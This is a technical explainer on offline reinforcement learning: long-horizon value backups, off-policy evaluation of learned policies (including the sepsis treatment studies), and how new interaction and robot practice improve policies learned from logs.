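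target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × (estimated value n steps later)

With 4,096 states, ordinary backups pass information through a chain of about 4,096 estimates, and 64-step backups through about 64. If each estimate adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimated value of the first state is off by about 41 with ordinary backups and 0.64 with 64-step ones.

These errors are largest near the start, where the two actions differ least in value. A wrong action in the first state wastes only one step, so the values differ by 1, whereas a wrong action in the hundredth state loses the progress made so far, and the difference is 100. Near the start, a small difference between the errors for the two actions is therefore enough to reverse the choice.

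In the experiments, success fell faster with one-step backups than with the other version as the lock got longer. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

The comparison was reasonably fair. A 64-step backup needs runs of consecutive actions, so the researchers used a log with 64 correct or 64 incorrect actions in a row. One-step backups did worse on this log than on their own log.

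### Shortening the horizon

On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues shortened the chain of estimates by using backups of 25 or 50 steps. They also tried splitting the policy into one part that picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another that chooses actions to reach it. With this split, the policy no longer has to learn how an arm's first movement depends on a goal a thousand steps away.

Their own method, SHARSA, does both. It trains a clone to propose subgoals like those in the log, draws 32 candidates from it, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. A second clone then chooses actions to reach that subgoal. The table gives success rates with a billion transitions. The maze results are from after 1 million training steps, and the others are from near the end of 5 million.

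| Task | One-step backups | 25- or 50-step backups | Cloning | Cloning with subgoals | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 5% | 82% | 0% | 19% | 48% |
| 20-button puzzle | 16% | 71% | 0% | 5% | 96% |
| 24-button puzzle | 16% | 36% | 0% | 4% | 71% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |

The methods in the first two columns differ only in backup length and tuning. With the same log and network size, one scored 5% in the maze and the other 82%, which is strong evidence that the lower score was not due to a lack of exploration. The evidence is weaker for the cubes, because no method reached most of the goals. Subgoals helped there even when the method did not use rewards, so errors in value estimates cannot be the whole explanation.

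A larger log sometimes reduced performance. With eight cubes, SHARSA succeeded 36% of the time after training on 100 million transitions, but only 21% with a billion.

### What longer backups give up

Longer backups rely on the logged behaviour being good over short stretches. In the log of 100 trips, one-step backups gave "enter" a value of 10. A two-step backup instead uses the rewards of the next two logged decisions. All fifty travellers who entered from A then went slow, so the target for "enter" is 0 + 1 = 1, and the learner chooses to quit for a reward of 3. The two-step backup relies on one fewer estimate, but without that estimate the learner can't stitch together parts of different trips.

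*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) gives a similar example on a small grid, where one bad reward on a logged path lowers the values of nearby states and hides the best first move. The scripts in the billion-transition experiments were aimless over long periods but fairly competent over short ones, which suits long backups. Long backups would work much less well on a log of people making poor choices at every step. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SHARSA also assumes competence over short periods, although a second version relaxes this assumption somewhat.

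### When segments hide the answer

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, January 2026) argues that a learner restricted to short segments of the recorded behaviour can fail even with unlimited data and a perfect network. In one example, a traveller turns left or right, walks down a long corridor, and receives a reward at the end, which is 1 if they turned left and 0 if they turned right. The learner sees only segments that begin after the turn and end before the reward. These segments look the same whichever way the traveller turned, so the learner cannot find out which turn was better.

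The second example concerns rewards that arrive after the segment ends. Suppose a greedy action gives a reward of 1 at each of 11 steps, but taking it even once brings a penalty of 100 after those steps. A learner that counts only the 11 steps will choose the greedy action every time and finish with −89, while a policy that never takes it finishes with 0. In a third example, the program's summary of each state does not distinguish between two branches that later lead to different rewards.

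Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if segments of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy. Any policy that produces the same segments as the best one must then earn the same full return. More data cannot make a problem meet this condition, because every new episode is cut into segments of the same length.

They describe their result as complementing the scaling experiments, and the two are compatible. Their proofs apply to learners whose decisions depend only on the segments, and in the examples the segments leave out something essential. Shortness alone does not cause the failure. Fitted Q iteration learns from four-tuples, which are single-step segments, yet it can carry a distant reward back because neighbouring four-tuples share a state. A 64-step backup likewise ends with an estimate of all later rewards, so it could learn about the penalty of 100,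 provided the state records whether the traveller has been greedy.

In the robot tasks, the state includes the positions of the cubes or the pattern of lights, so little important information can be lost between segments. That may not hold for a hospital record cut into windows of a few days, if an early treatment has a late effect that the measurements in between do not show.

### Halving the route

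Multi-step backups only postpone the problem, because they divide the length of the chain by a constant. If a task becomes 64 times longer, a 64-step backup faces a chain as long as a one-step backup did before. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, instead use the fact that a route can be split at any point along it. If a goal g is d steps away from s, its value is γᵈ, so for a state w on the shortest route

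V(s,g) = V(s,w) × V(w,g)

A learner can therefore combine two short journeys into a longer one. If the halves are equal, it takes 12 doublings to get from one step to 4,096. Taking the best of all possible midpoints would again favour overestimates, so the method considers only states on the logged route between s and g. The method matched the best multi-step backups on three of the long tasks without anyone having to choose n. The researchers left out the eight-cube task, where no method without subgoals had achieved anything.

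*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) develops this into a method called DCRL. It always splits a logged route in the middle and trains the short pieces before the longer ones that depend on them. Reversing this order in the maze reduced success from 93% to 18%. A separate part of the training joins routes from different episodes, since the halves of a single logged route can only reproduce that route.

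A long estimate inherits the errors of both its halves, so a shorter chain does not guarantee a smaller error. Jeon and Lee therefore measured the errors on combination locks with 256 to 2,048 states. As the lock got longer, the errors stayed nearly constant with DCRL but rose rapidly with ordinary 64-step backups and with a 64-step version of Transitive RL.

Their results from September 2026 change the picture of a general plateau. All the methods in the table learned from a billion transitions.

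| Method | Humanoid maze | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step backups with a cloning term | 5% | 19% | 11% | 0% |
| Multi-step backups | 78% | 92% | 53% | 0% |
| SHARSA | 42% | 90% | 55% | 15% |
| Transitive RL | 79% | 97% | 51% | 0% |
| DCRL | 93% | 100% | 87% | 5% |

The table may understate SHARSA's performance, which reached 71% on the 24-button puzzle in its developers' longer runs. DCRL's 87% is still a clear advance. In the 2025 experiments, every method scored zero on one of that puzzle's five goals. An average of 87% over five goals requires at least 35% on each, so logs of this kind did contain a way to reach that goal, but the earlier methods failed to find it.

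The cube tasks are still unsolved. With four cubes and 100 million transitions, DCRL succeeded 37% of the time and SHARSA 74%. These tasks are shorter than the maze, so Jeon and Lee conclude that length is not the only source of difficulty. They leave open why subgoals help so much.

The halving methods also apply to a narrower class of problems than ordinary backups do. Their multiplication rule generally fails when actions have random outcomes, and it works only when the aim is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Park and colleagues list general rewards and random outcomes as open problems, and most hospital and recommendation logs involve both.

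## What can be claimed for a policy before it is tried?

Park and colleagues ran a policy in a simulator, so they could report that it solved a 24-button puzzle 71% of the time. A hospital has no reliable simulator of its patients, and it needs to know how good a treatment rule is before using it on anyone. Off-policy evaluation uses a log that one policy produced to estimate how well another policy would do.

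### Why a held-out set is not enough

Suppose a hospital sets aside 1,000 recorded stays before training. It should set aside whole patients, because neighbouring hours of one stay are so alike that a program trained on some of them will look too accurate on the others. The average return of the held-out stays estimates the return of the doctors' own policy well, and the stays also show how often a clone would have chosen the doctor's treatment. Neither figure measures the return of a new policy, because wherever that policy would have chosen a different treatment, the record shows only what followed the doctor's choice.

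Nobody in the 100 logged trips entered from A and then went fast, so no held-out subset of those trips will contain a run of the policy that earns 10 from A.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting extends the reweighting of single decisions to whole episodes. Each logged episode gets a weight w, which compares how likely the new policy π and the logging policy μ were to take its actions:

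w = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

estimate = (1/N) Σ w × return

The product is over the steps of an episode, and the sum is over the N episodes. An episode whose actions are twice as likely under the new policy as under the policy that recorded the data counts twice. The probabilities of the next states cancel out because they are the same under both policies, so the method needs no model of the environment.

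The estimate is right on average if the log overlaps with the new policy, the logging probabilities are correct and no unrecorded information influenced the choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds a condition called consistency, which requires the recorded outcome to be the outcome of the action as defined. If "start the drug" covered many doses in the log and the hospital plans to use only one, consistency may fail.

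The main practical problem is variance. If a logging policy chooses between two actions at random for 10 steps, and a new policy always makes the same choice in the same state, a logged episode matches the new policy at every step with probability 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Of 10,000 logged episodes, about 10 match and have a weight of 1,024 each, and the rest have a weight of zero.

Suppose the new policy succeeds half the time, and success counts as 1. The log will contain about five successful episodes that match the new policy, and each adds 0.1 to the estimate. The standard error is about 0.23, so an estimate of 0.1 or 0.9 would not be surprising. About 3% of such logs would give an estimate above 1, which is impossible for a success rate. Running the policy 100 times would give a standard error of 0.05, and getting the same precision from a log would take about 205,000 episodes. If each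 episode had 20 steps, a log of 10,000 episodes would have only a 1% chance of containing any match.

Weighted importance sampling reduces the variance by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Here that gives the plain average of the ten matching episodes, which cannot exceed 1 and has a standard error of about 0.16. It also introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows. Another variant weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, so the estimate of a reward at the third step can use one episode in eight. This does not help when the only reward is survival at the end.

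*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) advises developers always to examine the importance weights, because only a few dozen patients in a log of thousands may be useful for evaluating a policy. It also suggests evaluating policies that give several actions some probability, because more of the log then contributes to the estimate.

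### Fitted value evaluation and the doubly robust estimate

Fitted value evaluation does not need matching episodes. It works like fitted Q iteration, but the backup uses the actions that the new policy would take next instead of the action with the highest estimate:

Q(s,a) = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

Levine and colleagues explain that repeating this backup leads to the policy's true values if each backup is computed exactly. The method can therefore estimate the value of the route from A that earns 10, even though no logged trip followed it.

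For an action missing from the data, such as "untried", the estimate is still only the network's guess. Reusing the values from training would be circular, because the learner chose its actions for their high values.

The doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. For a single decision, it averages the following over the log:

predicted reward of the new policy's action + w × (actual reward − predicted reward of the logged action)

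Suppose the new policy always takes action X, which earns 0.6 on average, but a model predicts 0.5. The logging policy takes X 10% of the time, so X appears in about 100 of 1,000 logged decisions, each with a weight of 10. With 100 appearances, the doubly robust estimate is 0.5 + (100 × 10 × 0.1)/1,000 = 0.6, which corrects the model's error. If X appeared 110 times with the same average reward, importance weighting alone would give 0.66 and the doubly robust estimate would be 0.61. The doubly robust estimate changes less because its weights multiply only the model's error.

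The estimate is right on average if either the model or the logging probabilities are correct, but it can be biased if both are wrong. Over many steps the weights still multiply, so a poor model brings back the high variance.

### Showing that a policy is no worse

A hospital may not need an exact value for a new policy if it can show that the policy is probably at least as good as current practice. The average logged return gives a good estimate of current practice. A high-confidence improvement test calculates a lower limit for the new policy's return, using a procedure that sets the limit above the policy's true return in at most, say, 5% of logs. The hospital adopts the new policy only if this limit is above the estimate for current practice.

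Strict limits need enormous logs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a lower limit by subtracting

W √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

from the estimate, where W is the largest possible weighted return and δ is the permitted chance of error. In the 10-step example W is 1,024. With 10,000 episodes and δ at 5%, the formula subtracts about 12.5 from a success rate that lies between 0 and 1. Reducing this margin to 0.1 would take about 157 million episodes.

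Researchers therefore often use the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the log and takes a low percentile of the results. This gives much narrower limits but a weaker guarantee. If a rare failure that would have had a large weight is missing from the log, it is also missing from every resample.

A developer can also build the comparison with the baseline into training, so that the learner departs from the logging policy only where it has enough examples of an alternative. Kumar and colleagues cite several papers that prove guarantees relative to the logging policy.

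A policy can be better than the baseline on average and much worse for one group. Suppose a learner in the running example needs 20 examples of an action before it may change how often that action is taken. "Fast" has only ten, so the learner still takes it on one visit in six, as in the log, and M is worth 2.5. Quitting at A is worth 3, so the learner quits there. The average return over the 100 starts rises from 2.7 to 2.95, but travellers from B, who earned 10 in the log, now earn 2.5.

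### Choosing a policy without trying it

Developers usually train many versions of a policy with different settings and then choose one. Choosing the version with the highest off-policy estimate again favours overestimates. With eight equally good policies and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.16, the highest estimate will be about 0.23 too high on average. A fair test of the chosen policy needs data that were not used to choose it.

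Most research papers avoid this difficulty by running the candidates in the real task. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many methods described as offline depend on such runs, and that the number of runs is often unlimited and unreported. Some papers also use a different range of settings for each task. Reported scores therefore partly reflect how much tuning each group did. Under the strictest definition of offline learning, a developer trains one policy from the log and deploys it without any trials.

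Jackson and colleagues compared ten methods on nine datasets to measure the effect of trials. For each method they trained 20 policies, with settings drawn at random from a fixed range. They then simulated a developer who chooses among eight of these policies and sees the return of only one episode per trial.

No method did well on every dataset. ReBRAC, a refinement of Fujimoto and Gu's method, was the best method for at least one number of trials on five datasets, and implicit Q-learning was on four. The three methods that learn a model of the world, including MOPO, never beat cloning outside the simulated walking and running tasks, which their developers had originally used to evaluate them.

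A few extra trials sometimes made the choice of policy worse. On one log from the hopping robot, some policies had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum, so one lucky episode could make an inferior policy look like the best. Running more episodes fixes this in a simulator, but every extra trial in a hospital involves a patient.

### The AI Clinician

These problems combine in the treatment of sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain and practice varies widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy for choosing both doses every four hours.

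The researchers developed the program from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. It grouped patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses, leaving out those that doctors had rarely used. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The researchers built 500 versions, chose the one with the highest lower limit on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States.

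Weighted importance sampling gave the policy a value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If we ignore the slight discount, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones also had the lowest mortality. Using separate hospitals was a sensible safeguard against choosing one of the 500 versions because it had scored well by chance, but it could not correct a fault in the evaluation method.

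Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, had described such faults earlier that year in an analysis of sepsis patients from the same Boston database. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients received treatment that matched the study's learned policy throughout. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that took the doctors' most common action in each state matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

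The estimators gave very different results. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A model learned from the data gave the policy a value of about 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to be about half as long. The learned policy also appeared better under a doubly robust estimator, but this advantage disappeared under an estimator that did not use the model.

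Under that second estimator, a policy of never treating anyone seemed best, because the only patients whose care matched it were those who received neither drug nor fluids, and they were less ill to begin with. The learned policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program gave the rarely tried alternative a higher value.

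Comparing mortality with the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended was no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues found that mortality was also lowest when this gap was small for a random policy and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, which are further from most recommendations, and they die more often whatever the policy recommends.

The learned policy also depended on how patients were grouped into states. The researchers grouped the same patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the grouping. The policies learned from the later groupings agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. When two policies choose different treatments for the same patient, at most one can be the better choice, so this much disagreement is a reason for caution even before anyone estimates a return.

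In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician and reported that giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy used only the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, so the same bias toward untreated patients could not explain its score. They also showed that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the logged decisions matched the recommended action.

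The reply explains the no-drug result but does not make the estimate for the AI Clinician reliable. If doctors take an action 5% of the time in a given state, there is some overlap for that decision, but a stay contains many decisions. Even if doctors followed the recommendation half the time, only one stay in 8,192 would match it for 13 decisions in a row. Komorowski and colleagues themselves described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), also on sepsis, left out statistical off-policy evaluation because it could give an obviously bad policy a high score.

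### When to start vasopressin

In their 2025 study of vasopressin, Kalimouttou and colleagues asked a narrower question, because all the patients were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They trained the rule on data from patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

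| Outside the California hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 California patients, the estimated difference was 15 points, but the interval included zero (−48 to 129), so the rule would have failed an improvement test there. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower for hours in which doctors acted as the rule recommended than for hours in which they did not (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

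This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had, because there was only one yes-or-no decision per hour and the result held in data from several hospital systems. Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two checks that should have shown no effect. They tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and whether always starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock was associated with mortality. They found no clear association in either check.

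However, the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave all parts of the reward equal weight. Doctors had started vasopressin in the recommended hour for only 14% of the patients who received it both in reality and under the rule. *ABC’S of AI* notes that a death subtracted 20 points while each reduction in the norepinephrine dose added 1, so many small gains could outweigh a death. The difference of 31 points therefore cannot be converted into a number of lives saved.

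The largest remaining doubt concerns causes missing from the data, such as the source of the infection and how quickly doctors brought it under control. According to *ABC’S of AI*, an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association with mortality if it was linked to both treatment and death by about 46% each. Randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs have found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials did not test this rule's timing, so they do not refute it, but they make a large benefit less likely.

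Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule on new patients, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a relevant trial that randomises the threshold for starting the drug. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until that dose reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of 31 July 2026.

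A smaller pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, listed in Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, compares early and later use in about 300 patients. Both trials can show whether starting vasopressin earlier helps, as the learned rule generally recommends, but not whether tailoring the time to each patient is better than using a simple threshold.

### A doctor with advice follows a third policy

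Off-policy evaluation assumes that people will follow the new policy exactly, but doctors can change or ignore a program's advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a different sepsis program, which recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. On 6,928 held-out patients, weighted importance sampling rated the program's policy 2.97 points above the doctors' (interval 1.22 to 4.61).

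The program's advantage over the doctors was significantly smaller in two groups of patients than in other patients, and these are the cases in which a doctor is most likely to want help. The difference was −1.43 for patients whose possible treatments varied widely in the data and −2.98 for those with abnormal results in several organ systems, though neither figure clearly shows that the program was worse than the doctors.

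The researchers then gave six difficult written cases to 228 critical-care physicians, and a panel of five experts rated every possible treatment. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when they saw the program's single recommendation. Always following that recommendation would have given an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many of the physicians who saw it chose a similar but better treatment.

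The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and the experiment measured agreement with experts on paper cases, not patients' outcomes. The experiment does show that an estimate for the program's policy may poorly predict what happens when doctors use the program. Patients would be treated according to how physicians respond to the program's advice, and a log from before the program existed contains no examples of that response.

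### What each claim requires

The claims below run from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim about the policy | What has to be true | Check that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| It imitates the log in familiar states | New cases come from the same source as the log | Agreement with the actions of held-out patients or episodes |
| It is probably no worse than the logging policy | The log overlaps with the policy, no hidden reasons affected the choices, conditions have not changed, and the logging probabilities or value estimates are accurate | A lower limit above the baseline, on fresh data with enough matching episodes |
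| It is near the best policy the log covers | No hidden reasons affected the choices, the log covers that policy well, and the learner can represent and find it | A proof whose conditions hold for this log, or an exact calculation in a small problem |
| It is near the best policy of all | The log covers the best policy, or outside knowledge limits what missing actions could earn | Trials of the missing actions, or evidence for that outside knowledge |

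A developer can support the first claim without exploration, but only for familiar states. Even in those states, a policy that accurately imitates mediocre doctors will make mediocre decisions.

The second claim is possible when people have varied their choices by accident, and it is easiest to make for policies close to the recorded behaviour. Results from the outside hospitals give some support to this claim for the vasopressin rule, provided that hidden causes do not explain them. If doctors had always given the same treatment in the same state, the log would overlap only with their own policy, and no improvement could pass the test.

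Without exploration, a developer can still make the third claim, but the comparison includes fewer policies. In a problem as small as the log of 100 trips, the developer can calculate the best covered policy. With a neural network and thousands of variables, nobody knows that policy's value, so a learned policy can't be compared with it. Showing that a policy beats several other learned policies is useful evidence for a weaker claim.

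If the log omits an action that might be better, it alone cannot support the fourth claim. Every held-out score, importance weight and confidence limit for the policy that goes fast at M is the same whether the reward for "untried" is 20 or −20. A developer could still justify the claim with knowledge from elsewhere, such as a rule that no action in the network has a reward above 10. Otherwise, someone has to take "untried" and record the reward.

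## How much does new interaction help?

New trips can show the reward for "untried", and they can also test a route that the learner has only calculated. The first traveller to enter from A and go fast at M will show whether the reward of 10 is also available from A.

When a learner acts, the results reveal which actions it has overestimated, and it reaches the states that its own mistakes lead to. The passive Atari programs improved considerably when even 10% to 20% of their training data came from their own play. The benefit depends on whether the new data contain an expert's advice or the results of the learner's own attempts, and on how the learner combines the new data with the log.

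### Asking an expert about the learner's own states

Suppose a clone of a good driver has drifted towards the kerb. The recordings don't show what the driver would do there, but the developer can ask the driver. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, whose paper contains the quadratic bound for cloning, proposed a procedure for this called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The clone drives, and the driver labels each state it reached with the right action. The developer adds these labels to the data, trains a new clone on all of it, and lets that one drive.

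The benefit of new interaction depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, and the learner errs in a share ε of the states it visits, the extra loss over T steps is at most about uTε. The bound for plain cloning is T²ε. With an error rate of 1%, 100 steps and a u of 2, the bound is 2 with interaction and 100 for plain cloning. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

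Foster, Block and Misra's later analysis weakened this argument by showing that plain cloning can do as well as interactive imitation if the learner can represent the expert's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, therefore studied learners that cannot, such as a small network that copies a large one. An expert driver may choose between two equally good lanes on a whim, or because of a cue too subtle for the small network. A learner that knows the value of each lane can take either, so it doesn't have to reproduce the expert's choice as a clone does.

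Their method starts from an exact formula for the learner's shortfall:

expert's return − learner's return = Σ average of [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action)]

The sum is over the steps of the task, Q is the action value under the expert's policy, and each average is over the states that the learner visits at that step. Choosing the other lane adds nothing to the sum. But recordings of the expert do not show which states the learner will visit, so the method builds the policy one step at a time. It fixes the first decision, runs the policy to find which states come next, asks the expert what to do in them, and then fixes the second. The learner has no access to rewards or Q, so it looks for choices that would lose little value under every candidate value function.

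The number of questions this takes does not depend on the number of states. Viano and colleagues prove that an offline imitator with the same knowledge has no such guarantee, because the data it needs must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's possible policies. For ten decisions, returns between 0 and 1, and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the formula for the guarantee gives about a billion questions, before smaller factors are included. The method needed far fewer in practice. With ten rounds of questions, it did better than cloning, DAgger and an offline method that used values, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

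Advice helps less when the logged behaviour is mediocre. If we ask the logged travellers what to do at M, five out of six will recommend going slow, and none of them knows what reward "untried" gives. To do better than its teachers, a learner needs to try actions itself and observe the rewards.

### Practising from an offline policy

In offline-to-online learning, a developer trains a policy on the log, lets it act, and continues training on the results. This avoids a long period of random behaviour, but it works well only if the starting policy can still change.

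Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that too much pessimism makes this harder. If the offline policy takes "untried" on one visit to M in a million, it will need a million visits on average to discover the reward, compared with a hundred if it takes "untried" on one visit in a hundred. They add that further training often narrows a policy's behaviour, because it mostly reinforces what the policy already does. A high starting return does not protect against this, as the 20-step lock showed. Ni and colleagues recommend that offline training leave some probability on uncertain actions and give the policy a memory so that it can respond to what it finds. Their paper is a position paper, so it relies on argument and other groups' experiments.

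Pessimism can also make a learner abandon good actions. Conservative Q-learning estimated the reward for "fast" at 5.2, although the true reward is 10. Suppose M had a fourth action with a reward of 6. After a few tries, the learner would estimate that reward accurately, rank the new action above "fast", and stop choosing "fast" until more practice corrected the older estimate. A successor, calibrated Q-learning, ties the offline estimates to the value of a reference policy. According to *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026), it can still unlearn good behaviour once practice begins.

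Starting from mediocre demonstrations causes the opposite problem, since the learner first has to unlearn the mistakes it copied. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) avoid this by having the learner copy the value of each state but no preference among actions. At M, "slow", "fast" and "untried" would all start at 2.5, the average under the logged proportions. One slow trip would pull the value of "slow" down towards 1, and the learner would switch to another action.

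Kadkol and Wong's demonstrations came from rules that a language model wrote for a small grid world, in which the learner has to find a key, unlock a door and fetch a box. They then deliberately replaced one or two of the skills in the rules with random actions. The learner still improved faster than one that started from scratch. However, it also continued to follow the rules in some of its exploratory steps, so the starting values may not account for all of the faster improvement.

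### Mixing the log with new data

A hybrid learner keeps the log and uses both old and new experience in each update. If the world has not changed, the log reduces the uncertainty left to resolve through new interaction, but if it has changed, a large log can outweigh the new evidence. Suppose a shop has a million old sales records with an average daily demand of 100, and launches a product whose true average is 80. After 10,000 records of the new product, the pooled average is still 99.8.

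Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, worked out when old data help in such cases. They measure regret, the total reward lost over K new episodes relative to the best policy. For a good learner without old data, regret grows in proportion to √K, so four times as many episodes only double it. Carelessly mixing old and new data can make regret grow in proportion to K, because the learner keeps repeating the same mistake.

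Their algorithm keeps one estimate from the new data alone and another from both sources, and relies on whichever is more trustworthy. Its regret is never worse than the guarantee for learning without the log. It does substantially better only if the log is large relative to K, covers the problem well, and comes from a world close enough to the new one. The difference it can tolerate between the two worlds shrinks in proportion to the coverage. Zhang and Sinclair also prove that no algorithm can do much better when the log covers the problem well, so the cases where theirs gains nothing from the log are not simply a defect of their method.

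The algorithm has to know in advance how much the environments may differ, which a shop launching a new product could only guess. The theory also assumes that the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of known features. Contrary to much of offline RL, Zhang and Sinclair find that if new interaction will follow, the log is more useful for making accurate estimates than for making pessimistic ones.

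### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Physical Intelligence's general-purpose robot model improved considerably with practice. Amin and colleagues let the robots attempt a task, and people recorded whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success, and the researchers used it to mark each action as better or worse than a set threshold. The robot model then learned to imitate all the actions, with these marks as an extra input. In use, it always receives the "better" mark.

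| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Over 90% success after the first round; 50% more items per hour after the second |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections in each | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

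On espresso making and a more varied laundry task, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The baseline was the same model after offline training and further demonstrations, so the comparison isolates the effect of practice reasonably well. On box assembly, the rate fell after the first round before it doubled.

Amin and colleagues report the number of attempts but not the hours they took. If every attempt had run to the time limit used in the tests, a round of T-shirt folding would have taken about 17 hours of robot time and a round of box assembly 160, excluding the time to reset the scene.

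The second network learns the returns of the behaviour that produced the data, so each round is close to the single improvement step described earlier. In the log of 100 trips, that step led the learner to quit at A, but practice can correct this without any backups. If a few travellers still enter under the new policy, they now go fast and earn 10. After 15 such trips, the average return for everyone who ever entered is (50 × 1 + 15 × 10)/65 ≈ 3.1, which is higher than the return for quitting. If the new policy never enters, the average doesn't change and the learner keeps quitting. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore little beyond the randomness in the policy and the operators' corrections.

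Dodeja and colleagues needed much less practice, on narrower tasks. They began with a clone trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations and derived action values from it:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s) + α × entropy of π in s

Here V(s) is the clone's average return from the state, which takes some trial runs to estimate, and the entropy measures how evenly the clone spreads its choices. The formula assumes that demonstrators choose more valuable actions more often, which is a sensible guess when the demonstrators are good. At M, most of the logged travellers chose "slow", the worse action, so with α at 1 the formula gives "slow" a value of 2.8 and "fast" 1.2.

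Practice can correct such errors. The researchers keep the derived values fixed for evaluating the clone's actions and train a second set of values for a new policy that learns from experience. At each step, the robot compares the clone's action with the new policy's and takes the one with the higher estimated value. Once the new policy has learned that "fast" earns 10, the robot would take that action at M instead of the clone's.

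On a real robot arm, one to two hours of practice raised success at inserting a peg from roughly 70% to 100%. The trained policy succeeded 3.75 times as often as the clone at fitting a pipe, and twice as often at collecting parts from bins that the researchers had rearranged since the demonstrations. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The trained policy often used the clone for reaching and grasping, then switched to actions learned through practice for the final insertion, where precision mattered most.

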